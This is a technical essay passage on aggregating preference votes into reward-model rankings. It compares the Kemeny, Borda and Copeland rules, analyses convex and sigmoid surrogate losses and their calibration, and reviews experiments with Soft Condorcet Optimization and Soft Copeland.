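*On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) shows that minimising a weighted count of contradicted comparisons is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method can do it in every case. If an algorithm could always do it in time polynomial in the number of options, every problem in the class NP would have a polynomial-time algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses the feedback arc set problem. Here, an arrow runs from the winner of each pair to the loser, weighted by the vote margin. A ranking contradicts every arrow that runs from a lower-ranked option to a higher-ranked one,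 so the best ranking minimises the total weight of those arrows. Finding it is equivalent to finding the set of arrows with the least total weight whose removal breaks every cycle.

Duchi and colleagues allow data in which people compare only some pairs, but their hardness result also holds for complete rankings. Each comparison of a over b can be replaced by two voters who rank every option. One ranks a first, then b, then the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest in the reverse order, then a, then b. Both prefer a to b, and they cancel out on every other pair, so the complete rankings produce the same vote margins as the original comparisons, doubled.

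This result concerns the worst case as the number of options grows. A computer can find the Kemeny ranking of four responses to one prompt by checking all 24 orders, and it can still check all 3,628,800 orders of ten responses. The difficulty becomes serious when many options must share one ranking, or when one set of weights determines the rewards for every prompt. Linear rewards reduce the number of possible rankings. Ge and colleagues note that this number grows no faster than a power of the number of options, but the exponent is proportional to the number of features. Checking every ranking is feasible with two or three features, but not with the 768 that Nasipuri and colleagues used. Copeland scores, by contrast, are easy to compute for any number of options because they only require counting pairwise wins.

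### Right on every pair, wrong on the ranking

The standard way to handle a step-shaped loss is to minimise a convex surrogate, a smoother loss that leads to the same answer. This works for a single pair. Let g be a's reward minus b's, let φ be a convex loss on this gap with a negative slope at zero, and let a share p of voters prefer a to b. The average loss is p·φ(g) + (1 - p)·φ(-g), and its slope at g = 0 is (2p - 1)·φ'(0). If p is above one half, this slope is negative, so the average loss falls as a's reward rises just above b's. Because the average loss is convex, it is higher at every negative gap than at zero. Minimising it therefore gives the majority's preferred option the higher reward, whether φ is the logistic, the exponential or the hinge loss.

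A surrogate loss for whole rankings is called calibrated if driving it low enough guarantees a correct ranking. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari define calibration for any measure of ranking quality in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*. For the Kemeny count, their definition requires that for every possible mix of votes there is some δ > 0 such that all scores whose surrogate loss is within δ of its lowest value sort into a Kemeny ranking. Without calibration, training can converge to a wrong ranking even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

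The logistic loss ranks each pair correctly when it is fitted to the original five votes on that pair alone. It would put C above A by 0.41, and C above B by the same amount. These two gaps together would make A and B equal, but all five voters prefer A to B, and fitting that preference as well raises A above C. Any rewards that put C level with or above A have a loss per voter at least 0.015 above the minimum, so for any δ below 0.015, every near-optimal reward function gives the wrong ranking.

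### Which convex losses fail

The earliest theorems on this subject cover losses built from pairs. Duchi and colleagues consider sums of terms h(w)·φ(r(a) - r(b)), where w is the weight of a recorded preference for a over b, h is a continuous increasing function with h(0) = 0, and φ is convex and meets a mild condition that every loss with a lower bound satisfies. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. Even with unrestricted scores r, no loss of this form is calibrated, and neither is a variant in which h(w) sets a target for r(a) - r(b) instead of multiplying the loss.

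Duchi and colleagues were surprised that the failure persists in what they call the low-noise setting, where if a beats b and b beats c, then a must beat c by at least the sum of those two vote margins. This condition rules out cycles and makes the best ranking easy to find. One of their proofs uses data of this kind. Out of every 100 comparisons, X beats Y in 25, Y beats Z in 1, X beats Z in 50 and Z beats X in 24. The majority ranking is X, Y, Z, but minimising the logistic loss gives rewards of about 0.79 for X, 0 for Z and -2.47 for Y. Y's reward is far below X's because Y lost all 25 of their comparisons, while the divided results between X and Z keep those two close. The single comparison between Y and Z has too little weight to raise Y above Z. The error in this case is small, since the fitted ranking contradicts 25 comparisons and the best one contradicts 24.

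This example depends on people comparing some pairs far more often than others. Duchi and colleagues also prove that in the low-noise setting, ordering the options by net vote margin agrees with every majority. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, that order is the Borda ranking, which the logistic loss produces if rewards are unrestricted. So the logistic loss finds the majority ranking when the data is balanced and noise is low.

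However, the low-noise condition is hard to satisfy on balanced data. In the original five votes, C beats A by one vote and A beats B by five, so C would have to beat B by six, which is impossible with five voters. If n voters compare every pair of ten options, the condition requires the nine vote margins between neighbours in the majority ranking to add up to at most n. These margins can therefore average at most n/9, so strong agreement about several neighbouring pairs breaks the condition.

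Duchi and colleagues propose a loss for low-noise data, balanced or not, that is linear in the reward gaps and has a penalty to keep the rewards finite. Minimising it ranks the options by net vote margin. They tested it on movie ratings, weighting each pair by the difference in its ratings to produce low-noise comparisons. Its test error was 0.461 to 0.465, against 0.474 to 0.480 for the hinge and logistic losses. On the five votes, it would put A first, as the logistic loss does.

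### No convex loss on individual votes is calibrated

The hardness result makes it unlikely that a more elaborate convex loss, such as one that uses a voter's whole ranking at once, would succeed either. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) explains that most convex functions can be minimised efficiently to any fixed accuracy, and that for a calibrated loss some fixed accuracy would be enough to obtain the Kemeny ranking. A calibrated convex loss would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

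In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari had already proved, without relying on this unproven belief, that no loss that is convex in the scores and has a lower bound is calibrated for the count of contradicted preferences. Their theorem covers losses of any structure, as long as each option has one score and sorting the scores gives the ranking. The scores are again unrestricted, and the proof needs only three options.

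The five cyclic votes illustrate why no convex loss is calibrated. Suppose one were. If the electorate tilts slightly towards the second group, the loss must produce rewards that rank the options B, C, A. If it tilts slightly towards the third, the rewards must rank them C, A, B. The tilts can be arbitrarily small, so both sets of rewards come close to the lowest loss on the original votes. By convexity, so does every set of rewards on the straight line between them. Along this line, C stays above A while B falls from first place to last. Just after B falls below C, the order is C, B, A. This ranking contradicts seven pairwise preferences instead of six, so the loss is not calibrated. Calauzènes and colleagues use a different example, in which some voters rank all three options and the others compare only one pair.

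This theorem's examples involve cycles, where pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement, but the Kemeny rule must still choose the least bad ranking. The theorem therefore does not show that every convex loss violates that axiom. The logistic loss does violate it, as the original five votes show.

Calauzènes and Usunier show that a calibrated convex loss exists for an objective exactly when each vote can give each option a number of points such that sorting by average points always yields an optimal ranking. In that case, least-squares regression on the points is also calibrated, so more sophisticated convex losses do not extend the set of objectives that training can reach. A small change in how one measures disagreement between rankings can determine whether such points exist. If the distance between two rankings is the sum of squared differences in position, Borda points work,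 which fall by one with each place in a voter's ranking. If the distance is the number of pairs in opposite order, as in the Kemeny rule, no such points exist.

### What the theorems leave open

Non-convex losses can be calibrated. Calauzènes and Usunier construct one by adding random noise to the scores before sorting them and averaging the objective over the noise. Replacing each step in K with a sigmoid is a related idea. But Calauzènes and Usunier also prove that if no convex loss is calibrated for an objective, then any calibrated loss that is bounded and has a bounded slope must have bad local valleys for a non-negligible share of possible vote distributions. Gradient descent cannot leave such a valley without climbing, and the valley's lowest point is above the global minimum. In their simulations with eight items, a search-engine measure called expected reciprocal rank had several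 local minima for nearly 70 per cent of random vote distributions, and as many as 23 for some. These figures are for expected reciprocal rank itself, which differs from the Kemeny count, but training on the noise-averaged version also got stuck in some runs.

Another possibility is to predict more than one number per option. Calauzènes and Usunier credit Harish Ramaswamy and Shivani Agarwal with the convex calibration dimension, the smallest number of predicted values for which some convex loss is calibrated. The Kemeny count depends on the votes only through the share preferring a to b in each pair, and least-squares regression can estimate those shares. The model must predict one number per pair, or 45 for ten options. It then no longer outputs a reward for each response, and turning the 45 shares into a ranking is the original NP-hard problem.

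The 2012 theorem also assumes that the loss applies to each vote separately and that training averages the results. A developer can instead combine the votes first and apply the loss to the combined data. Duchi and colleagues do this in their 2013 paper, for instance by averaging everyone's comparisons for a query into a single table. Combining the votes first cannot make the Kemeny ranking easy to find when majorities form cycles. Pairwise majority consistency is a weaker requirement that training a convex loss on majority labels can satisfy.

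## Replacing the disagreement count with a sigmoid

The Kemeny count has no usable gradient because each vote costs either 0 or 1, with a jump where two rewards cross. A sigmoid turns the jump into a slope. Lanctot and colleagues build Soft Condorcet Optimization, their method for ranking AI systems, on this replacement. Their loss is

S(r) = Σ n(a,b) · σ((r(b) - r(a))/τ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different options and τ is the temperature. A vote for a over b costs almost nothing if r puts a far above b, 1/2 if the two tie, and almost 1 if r puts a far below b. An and colleagues propose the same formula for reward models under the name Soft Kemeny.

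The table compares the sigmoid and logistic losses on a single vote, both at a temperature of 1. A negative gap means that the rewards contradict the vote.

| Reward gap | Logistic loss | Size of its slope | Sigmoid loss | Size of its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| -3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| -10 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

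The logistic loss gives a vote a larger penalty the more strongly the rewards contradict it, so a few strongly contradicted votes can outweigh a larger number of mildly contradicted ones. The sigmoid loss caps the penalty for each vote at 1, so the total is close to a count of disagreements. But a vote that the rewards strongly contradict has almost no influence on training.

When voters disagree about a pair, their votes partly cancel. Write m for the vote margin of a over b and g for the reward gap r(a) - r(b). Because σ(-x) = 1 - σ(x), the pair's total cost is n(b,a) + m · σ(-g/τ), and its slope in g is

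-(m/τ) · σ(g/τ) · σ(-g/τ).

A 3-2 split therefore has the same effect on training as one uncontested vote. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the majority's choice, no matter how large the gap already is, whereas the logistic loss on a 3-2 split is lowest at a gap of 0.41.

If there is a Condorcet winner, raising its reward always lowers the sigmoid loss, so no finite rewards are optimal. Lanctot and colleagues keep the rewards, which they call ratings, within a fixed range, normally 0 to 100. Every option starts at the midpoint. Each training step samples a batch of votes, moves the ratings slightly against the gradient, and sets any rating outside the range to the nearest endpoint.

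### An average over random rankings

The sigmoid loss can be interpreted exactly in terms of the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a random ranking from the top down. The model draws the first option with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), then repeats this with the remaining options until none are left. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each r/τ and sorting the results produces the same distribution of rankings.

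In this model, b comes above a with probability exp(r(b)/τ) / (exp(r(a)/τ) + exp(r(b)/τ)), which equals σ((r(b) - r(a))/τ). This is the sigmoid loss for a vote for a over b. S(r) sums this loss over all votes, so it is the expected number of votes that a random ranking from the model contradicts.

The five votes from earlier (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B) illustrate this. The table uses a temperature of 1 and rewards of 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for B.

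| Ranking | Probability | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 48.6% | 4 |
| A, C, B | 21.6% | 5 |
| C, B, A | 17.9% | 9 |
| B, C, A | 6.6% | 10 |
| A, B, C | 2.9% | 6 |
| B, A, C | 2.4% | 11 |

The average, weighted by probability, is 5.73, and the formula for S(r) gives the same number.

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so S(r) is never below the Kemeny count, which is 4 here. If the rewards are in a Kemeny order, multiplying them by a large number concentrates almost all the probability on that ranking. The loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to 4, but at finite rewards every ranking keeps some probability, so the loss stays above 4. This holds at every temperature, because the loss depends only on r/τ and unbounded rewards can be scaled to offset any τ.

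Nearly minimising the loss also guarantees the right ranking. Sorting the rewards gives the model's most probable ranking, which has a probability of at least 1/6 with three options. If that ranking contradicted five or more votes, the loss would be at least 4 + 1/6, so any rewards with a lower loss rank the options C, A, B. The same argument works for any number of options, with a smaller fraction in place of 1/6. The sigmoid loss is therefore calibrated for the Kemeny count, unlike any convex loss that has a lower bound and applies to each vote separately. Calauzènes and Usunier obtain a calibrated loss by averaging over noisy scores, and with Gumbel noise it is the same as the sigmoid loss.

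The guarantee extends to linear rewards if they can express a Kemeny ranking and the weights can grow without limit. When one ranking agrees with a strict majority on every pair, it is the only Kemeny ranking. Driving the sigmoid loss towards its lowest value then produces that ranking whenever the features allow it, as pairwise majority consistency requires. The logistic loss can fail to produce that ranking under the same conditions.

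If linear rewards cannot express any Kemeny ranking, minimising the sigmoid loss may not even give the best ranking they can express. In the earlier example, three options, here called X, Y and Z, have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, so linear rewards can produce only the orders X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X. Suppose that 26 of 100 voters rank X over Y over Z, 37 rank Z over X over Y, and 37 rank Y over Z over X. The order X, Y, Z is better because it contradicts 148 pairwise votes, while Z, Y, X contradicts 152. But the sigmoid loss is lowest, at 143.7, when the weight is about τ, which ranks the options Z, Y, X.

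The loss can fall below 148 because the random rankings include some that no linear reward can express. At this weight, the model gives a combined probability of almost 40 per cent to two of these rankings (Z, X, Y and Y, Z, X), which contradict only 126 votes each. Training lowers the loss by spreading probability across several rankings, even though the reward model will eventually produce only one.

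Lowering the temperature does not help here if the weight is free to change, because the best weight shrinks in proportion and the order stays Z, Y, X. It helps only if the weight is restricted to 1 or -1, because the loss is then lower for -1 at temperatures below about 0.31, which gives the order X, Y, Z.

This difference matters for two theorems that An and colleagues prove about the limit as the temperature falls to zero. In the first, the average loss for a fixed reward function with no ties approaches the share of comparisons that the rewards contradict. For example, with the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 above, the total loss is 5.73 at a temperature of 1, 4.73 at 0.5 and 4.11 at 0.25.

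The second theorem lets the rewards change with the temperature. For each temperature, it takes a reward function that minimises the loss. Any limit these functions approach as the temperature falls has the fewest disagreements of all the rankings the model can express. The proof assumes that the minimising functions exist and that the limit has no ties. If the rewards are unbounded and unrestricted, the loss generally has no minimum. In the example with X, Y and Z, a minimum exists at every temperature, but the best weight shrinks to zero, where all three options tie. Fixing the scale of the rewards, for example with weights of length 1 or ratings in a closed interval, ensures that minimising functions exist.

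### What bounds and weight decay cost

Lanctot and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, every global minimum within the allowed range gives it the highest possible rating. They add that other options may share this rating. They argue that raising the winner's rating, with the others fixed, improves every majority comparison involving the winner. This argument does not carry over to linear rewards, because changing one option's reward generally changes the reward of others.

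In the five-vote example, the Condorcet winner, C, shares first place with A if the range of allowed ratings is too narrow. Suppose that ratings must lie in an interval of width W. C goes to the top and B, which loses to both others, goes to the bottom. A's 5-0 win over B pushes it up, while its 2-3 loss to C pushes it down. If A is at the top with C, the gap between them is zero, so the downward push is at its maximum of 1/4, in units of 1/τ. The upward push is 5 · σ(W/τ) · σ(-W/τ), which shrinks as the interval widens. It falls below 1/4, so that A drops below C, only when W/τ exceeds about 2.89.

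| Interval width divided by temperature | C's lead over A, divided by temperature | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (tie) | 5.22 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 4.52 |
| 6 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 4.03 |

When the interval is wide, A's optimal value is slightly above the middle. With a range of 0 to 100 and a temperature of 1, the optimum would be about 51 for A, 100 for C and 0 for B. A bound this wide has almost no effect on the ranking or the lowest possible loss.

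Weight decay can do more damage, because it can put A above C. Suppose that training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the total loss over the five votes. At a high temperature, the reward gaps are small relative to τ, and each sigmoid is close to a straight line with a slope of 1/(4τ). The loss is then nearly linear in the rewards, and together with the penalty it is lowest at about

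r(a) = (total votes won by a - total votes lost by a) / (4λτ).

The rewards are proportional to the net vote margins (+4 for A, +2 for C and -6 for B), so minimising the loss gives the Borda ranking, as minimising Duchi and colleagues' penalised linear loss does.

The temperature at which the top-ranked option changes depends on the penalty. If we measure rewards in units of τ, the loss depends on τ and λ only through the product λτ². For the five votes, A comes first when this product is above about 0.64, and C comes first when it is below. The change happens at a temperature of 8 when λ = 0.01 and at about 2.5 when λ = 0.1. A developer who strengthens the weight decay while keeping τ fixed can therefore move unintentionally from the Kemeny ranking to the Borda ranking.

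### Why training may stop too early

Stopping too early has a similar effect. When all ratings start equal, every sigmoid has the same slope, so the first step of gradient descent changes the ratings in proportion to the net vote margins, and A rises twice as far as C. As the gap between A and B grows, the unanimous votes on that pair lose influence relative to the votes on the two pairs split 3-2. C then overtakes A, but a developer who stops before that point gets the Borda ranking.

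Lanctot and colleagues counted how many steps full gradient descent needed to reach C, A, B on these votes.

| Temperature | Steps at a learning rate of 0.01 | Steps at a learning rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 289 | 28 |
| 1 | 1,158 | 115 |
| 2 | 4,661 | 463 |

Doubling the temperature roughly quadruples the number of steps, because it halves the slope at any given value of r/τ and doubles the distance the ratings must move to reach that value.

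Once a pair is in the majority's order, its ratings keep moving apart, but more and more slowly. The slope shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the gap grows by one unit of temperature, so each further unit multiplies the total number of steps by about the same factor. At a temperature of 1, widening the gap from 10 to 20 would take about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10 did.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a larger problem. It used language models to write search algorithms for playing games and compared them with 15 standard algorithms. It treated the ranking of the algorithms on each game as one ballot and combined the ballots with Soft Condorcet Optimization. With a temperature of 1, a learning rate of 0.05, batches of 32 and 3,000 steps, the ratings all ended between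 about 490 and 512, although the allowed range was 0 to 1,000.

Li and colleagues attribute this narrow band to the shape of the sigmoid. The bounds cannot be the cause, since the interval is 1,000 times as wide as the temperature. If one algorithm was the Condorcet winner, it would have a rating of 1,000 at the global minimum, so the reported ratings reflect where training stopped and are hard to interpret as measures of strength. Li and colleagues therefore also report the percentage of games in which one algorithm outranks another. On the 50 games used to develop them, the new algorithms had an average rating of 509.3, against 503.9 for PUCT, a standard search method, and they outranked PUCT in 65 per cent of the games.

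A very low temperature makes the loss resemble the Kemeny count more closely but also restores the count's flat regions. Suppose training on the five votes starts with rewards of 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B. At a temperature of 1, raising C's reward lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.47. At a temperature of 0.01, the same gaps are 50 times the temperature and the rate is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so gradient descent leaves the order at A, C, B. Starting with equal rewards avoids this problem at first, but it can return if some pairs develop large gaps in the wrong direction before others have had much effect.

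Cycles cause problems at any temperature. In the earlier cyclic example (one voter for A over B over C, two for B over C over A, two for C over A over B), the Kemeny rankings B, C, A and C, A, B each contradict six pairwise votes. Full-batch gradient descent from equal rewards moves C up and A down by the same amount, while B stays in place because its gradient is zero. It converges to the order C, B, A, with neighbouring rewards about 1.42 temperatures apart and a loss of 6.78. The full gradient is zero there, but moving B towards either end would lower the loss. Sampling the votes in random batches would push B off this point, and it would then move to one end, giving a Kemeny ranking.

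Small disturbances do not help if training starts in the order A, B, C with neighbouring rewards two temperatures apart. The loss starts at 8.18, and gradient descent lowers it by spreading the rewards further in the same order. The loss approaches 8, the number of votes that A, B, C contradicts, instead of 6. The search that swaps neighbours gets stuck at the same ranking. By Calauzènes and Usunier's theorem, a bounded calibrated loss cannot avoid bad local valleys like this one.

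### A convex alternative that returns to Borda

Lanctot and colleagues also try a Fenchel-Young loss, which is convex. It too adds Gumbel noise to the ratings and sorts them into a random ranking, but it then compares each option's position in that ranking with its position in a voter's ranking, rather than counting contradicted votes. The difference between the two positions is the option's gradient, which is zero when the rankings agree.

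Counting an option's position by the number of options below it makes the average gradient easy to calculate. If ε is the scale of the noise, a ranks above b in the random ranking with probability σ((r(a) - r(b))/ε). The expected number of options below a is therefore the sum of these probabilities over all b. Subtracting the number of options that the voter ranks below a gives

Σ σ((r(a) - r(b))/ε) - (number of options the voter ranks below a).

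Each option b that the voter ranks below a thus contributes σ - 1, and each option ranked above a contributes σ. These are the same terms as in the slope of the logistic loss, apart from a factor of ε. With Gumbel noise, the Fenchel-Young loss is therefore the logistic loss on all the pairs in the vote, up to scale and a constant. Lanctot and colleagues count positions from the top in their main text, so a training step has to add the difference to the ratings. In their appendix they count from the bottom, which reverses the sign, so the step subtracts the difference.

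This explains why Lanctot and colleagues find that the Fenchel-Young loss puts A first for the five votes, although C is the Condorcet winner. They themselves attribute the result to the gradient, which weights a mistake by the difference in positions, whereas the Kemeny count weights all contradicted pairs equally. They also note that Elo, the chess rating system, gives a similar result. Elo fits the Bradley-Terry model to wins and losses, so it also minimises a logistic loss.

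The two losses start from the same random rankings and differ only in which expected value they use. Using the expected positions of the options gives a convex loss and the Borda ranking, while using the expected number of contradicted votes gives a non-convex loss and, if training succeeds, the Kemeny ranking.

### How well training works in practice

The main experiment used 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data that includes elections and sports results. For sets with a Condorcet winner, Lanctot and colleagues recorded how often gradient descent on the sigmoid loss ranked it first. For the 865 sets with at most ten options, they also computed the exact Kemeny ranking and measured the share of pairs that the two rankings ordered differently.

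| Number of options | Sets of rankings | Condorcet winner ranked first | Average share of pairs that differ from Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-3 | 126 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 162 | 100% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 135 | 100% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 109 | 99% | 0.043 |
| 7-10 | 333 | 94-97% | 0.023-0.032 |
| 11-50 | 3,186 | 98-99% | not computed |
| 51-100 | 567 | 92% | not computed |
| 101-500 | 7,529 | 98-99% | not computed |
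| More than 500 | 533 | 56% | not computed |

The largest average difference, 0.043 for six options, is about two thirds of a pair out of 15. Some of this difference may not be error, because a set of votes can have several Kemeny rankings and the comparison uses only one. Lanctot and colleagues say in their discussion that the method finds the Condorcet winner at least 96 per cent of the time with up to 500 options. Their detailed results are slightly worse, with 94 per cent for nine options and 92 per cent for 51 to 100.

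Since every global minimum gives the Condorcet winner the highest allowed rating, a miss means either that training did not reach the minimum or that another option shared the top rating. Both explanations are plausible for the largest sets, which had 2,190 options and 50 votes on average. For these sets, Lanctot and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5. The allowed range was then 200 times the temperature, so the average gap between neighbouring ratings was less than a tenth of the temperature. At gaps this small the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the loss barely distinguishes between counting neighbouring options' wins and adding up their vote margins.

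The match rates show that gradient descent usually finds the Condorcet winner. Without match rates for Elo or the Borda rule on the same data, we can't tell how often the sigmoid loss changes the outcome.

Lanctot and colleagues also tried to find the global minimum directly with sigmoidal programming, which repeatedly divides the possible reward gaps into smaller regions and discards those that cannot contain the minimum. In theory it gets as close to the minimum as the user asks, though the time required can grow exponentially. It ranked the Condorcet winner first in every set with two or three options and 99 per cent of those with four, but only 66 per cent of those with five. Many runs failed because of numerical problems, even after the researchers loosened the required accuracy from 0.0001 to 0.01, and they did not use the method on larger sets. Five options have only 120 possible rankings,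 so checking each one would have been easier.

When the data covers few of the pairs, the choice between the two losses seems to matter less. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments of four-player games among 20 players whose true skill they knew. When at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met, both the sigmoid and the Fenchel-Young loss recovered the true order better than the other methods tested. When the simulation chose opponents at random, both already did so with 38 per cent of the pairs missing, although Elo did about as well there. One loss targets the Borda ranking and the other the Kemeny ranking, but both worked, perhaps because the simulated players differed only in skill and luck, so there were no real conflicts between voters to resolve.

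The largest test used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a strategy game for seven players. The 52,958 people in them played an average of about four games each. Lanctot and colleagues trained on 28,049 games and used the resulting ratings to predict the order of the players in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. Guessing would misorder an average of 10.5 of the 21 pairs of players in each game. At its best, the sigmoid loss misordered 8.10 pairs and the Fenchel-Young loss 8.05. Elo and a Copeland rule both misordered 8.34.

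These differences are small and probably depend partly on when training stopped. The sigmoid loss did best after about 190,000 steps and the Fenchel-Young loss after 600,000. Both then got worse, which Lanctot and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The figures are the lowest points on the test games, so they make both methods look somewhat better than they are. If Elo treats each game as 21 separate comparisons, it has the same minimum as the Fenchel-Young loss with Gumbel noise, and the gap between those two would come from how far each method was trained rather than from the loss.

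All these experiments give each option its own rating, but a reward model has to score options that nobody has compared. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (Valle, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid loss to train a small neural network that scores any colour. Some image-processing operations need to know which of several colours is highest or lowest, and colours have no natural order. Three fixed rules served as voters. The first compares colours by red, then green, then blue; the second by green, then blue, then red; and the third by blue, then red, then green.

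Valle and colleagues trained the network, which had 64 hidden units, on the 102,400 pixel colours of 100 small photographs. At a temperature of 1, the loss levelled off after about 60 of the 100 passes through the data, and it followed a similar path on 100 other photographs. The network ranked black lowest and white highest, as all three voters do. From a sample of colours, Valle and colleagues conclude that its ranking generally agrees with the majority order. They did not compare it with an exact Kemeny ranking, which would be impractical to compute for so many colours. The experiment therefore shows that the loss can train a network, but not how close the resulting ranking is to the optimum.

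The choice of voters makes that question harder to answer. On pure red, green and blue, the three rules form a cycle, because two put red above green, two put green above blue, and two put blue above red. The network ranked maroon second-lowest and cyan second-highest in the sample, as did the voter who starts with green. The votes on the three pure colours don't favour that voter over the other two, so the network's ranking must depend on the other colours in the photographs or on its random starting weights.

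## The soft Copeland loss and the ranking it produces

The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat and ignores the size of each majority. An and colleagues propose a smooth loss for this rule, Soft Copeland, as part of their framework, Differential Voting. In this framework, a developer picks a voting rule and then trains with a differentiable loss whose minimum, given unlimited data, is supposed to reproduce that rule. The framework also matches the logistic loss with Borda and Soft Kemeny, the sigmoid loss, with Kemeny. Each loss takes one comparison at a time, so Soft Copeland or Soft Kemeny could replace the logistic loss in an existing training run.

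### How the loss is built

Soft Copeland uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. For two options with reward gap g = r(a) - r(b), the edge score is tanh(g/τ), where τ is the temperature. (An and colleagues also have a setting β for how quickly the score levels off; τ covers both here.) The loss on a comparison in which a voter preferred a to b can then be written as

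-tanh(g/τ) + (λ/2) · g²,

where λ is the strength of a quadratic penalty on the gap. Its slope in g is

-(1/τ) · (1 - tanh²(g/τ)) + λg.

The first term pushes a's reward above b's. This push is strongest when the two rewards are equal and weakens as they move apart in either direction. The second term pulls the rewards back together, more strongly as the gap grows.

The loss needs the penalty because the edge score alone has no best gap. If a share p > 1/2 of voters prefers a, the average of the first part of the loss is -(2p - 1) · tanh(g/τ), which keeps falling as g grows and never reaches its limit of -(2p - 1). With the penalty, the loss eventually rises again, and the best gap is where the slopes of the two terms cancel. The table gives that gap for a single pair at τ = 1 and λ = 0.1.

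| Share of voters who prefer a | Best reward gap |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1.58 |

The Copeland rule counts each of the three rows as one win for a. Soft Copeland gives the rows different gaps, which can affect the ranking when there are several pairs.

### What the two theorems prove

An and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for one pair in isolation, the best gap gives the majority's choice the higher reward. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses also get an isolated pair right, but the logistic loss produces the Borda ranking when it fits all the pairs at once.

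The second theorem concerns a fixed reward function r as the smoothing vanishes. If no two options have the same reward, each edge score approaches 1 or -1. The sum of an option's edge scores against all its rivals therefore approaches the number of options that r ranks below it minus the number that r ranks above it.

That resembles a Copeland score, which one can also count as majorities won minus majorities lost, except that the signs in this limit come from the rewards rather than the votes. If r gives three options the rewards 2, 1 and 0, their limiting scores are 2, 0 and -2 whatever the voters prefer. The theorem therefore recovers the order that r already has, but doesn't establish which r training will produce.

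### Vote margins in the total loss

To find that out, we have to add up the loss over all voters and pairs. Write m(a,b) for the vote margin of a over b. Because tanh(-x) = -tanh(x), opposing votes on a pair cancel, and the edge scores contribute

-Σ m(a,b) · tanh((r(a) - r(b))/τ),

with one term for each pair of options. As the temperature falls, each tanh becomes the sign of a reward gap. A vote that agrees with the ranking then contributes -1 and a vote that contradicts it contributes 1. If K is the number of contradicted votes and N the number of all votes, the total is 2K - N. The ranking that minimises it is the one that minimises K, which is the Kemeny ranking.

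Apart from the penalty, Soft Copeland and Soft Kemeny are equivalent losses at every temperature, because tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) - 1. The loss -tanh(g/τ) therefore equals 2σ(-2g/τ) - 1, which is the sigmoid loss at half the temperature, doubled and lowered by 1. Doubling a loss or shifting it by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

A true Copeland objective would replace each vote margin with its sign, so that a 51-49 majority counted as much as a unanimous one. A loss computed from one vote cannot do this, because the winning side can't be determined from a single vote. The developer has to find the majority first, and even a convex loss trained on majority labels can then produce the Copeland ranking.

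A different S-shaped function wouldn't help either. If a loss adds up over votes and its sharp limit depends only on the order of the options, then a ranking with the lowest total for each of two groups of voters also has the lowest total for the groups combined. Ge and colleagues call this property "separability" and prove that Kemeny has it and Copeland does not. In their example, a group of five voters and a group of three produce the same Copeland ranking of seven options, with a first and b second. When the groups merge, b beats all six rivals and a beats only five, so b moves ahead of a.

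### The penalty and the Borda ranking

At high temperatures the penalty takes over, much as weight decay does with the sigmoid loss. Once again, the ranking depends on the two settings only through the product λτ². When this product is large, tanh(g/τ) is close to g/τ near the best gaps. With vote margins expressed as shares of the voters, the loss per voter on each pair is then about

(λ/2) · (g - m(a,b)/(λτ))²,

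plus a constant. Training becomes a least-squares fit of the reward gaps to the vote margins. With k options and rewards that average zero, the solution is

r(a) = (sum of a's vote margins) / (kλτ),

so sorting by reward gives the Borda ranking.

On the earlier five votes (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B), the loss switches from one rule to the other at λτ² of about 0.34. C comes first below this value, as it does under Kemeny and Copeland, but A comes first above it, even though C is the Condorcet winner. No fixed setting guarantees Condorcet consistency, although An and colleagues state that Soft Copeland inherits it from Copeland.

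The switching point also moves when pairs of voters with exactly opposite rankings join the electorate. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) studies rules whose outcome depends only on the vote margins, including Borda and Copeland. All such rules satisfy the Neutral Reversal axiom, which requires that adding such a pair of voters leave the outcome unchanged.

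Soft Copeland violates this axiom. Adding 45 pairs of voters with opposite rankings to two copies of the five votes leaves the vote margins unchanged, so the edge scores contribute the same total as before. But each new comparison adds its own penalty, so the total penalty becomes ten times as large relative to the margins. The switching point drops from 0.34 to 0.034, so at λτ² = 0.1 the 90 extra voters move A into first place even though their rankings cancel out. With any fixed settings, soft Copeland produces the Borda ranking when the electorate is closely enough divided.

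### A hundred voters who separate the three rules

Copeland and Kemeny both return C, A, B on the five votes, but they differ on an electorate of 100 voters and five options. In that electorate, A beats B, C and D by 51 votes to 49. B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, also by 51 to 49. E beats A, and B, C and D each beat E, all by 59 to 41.

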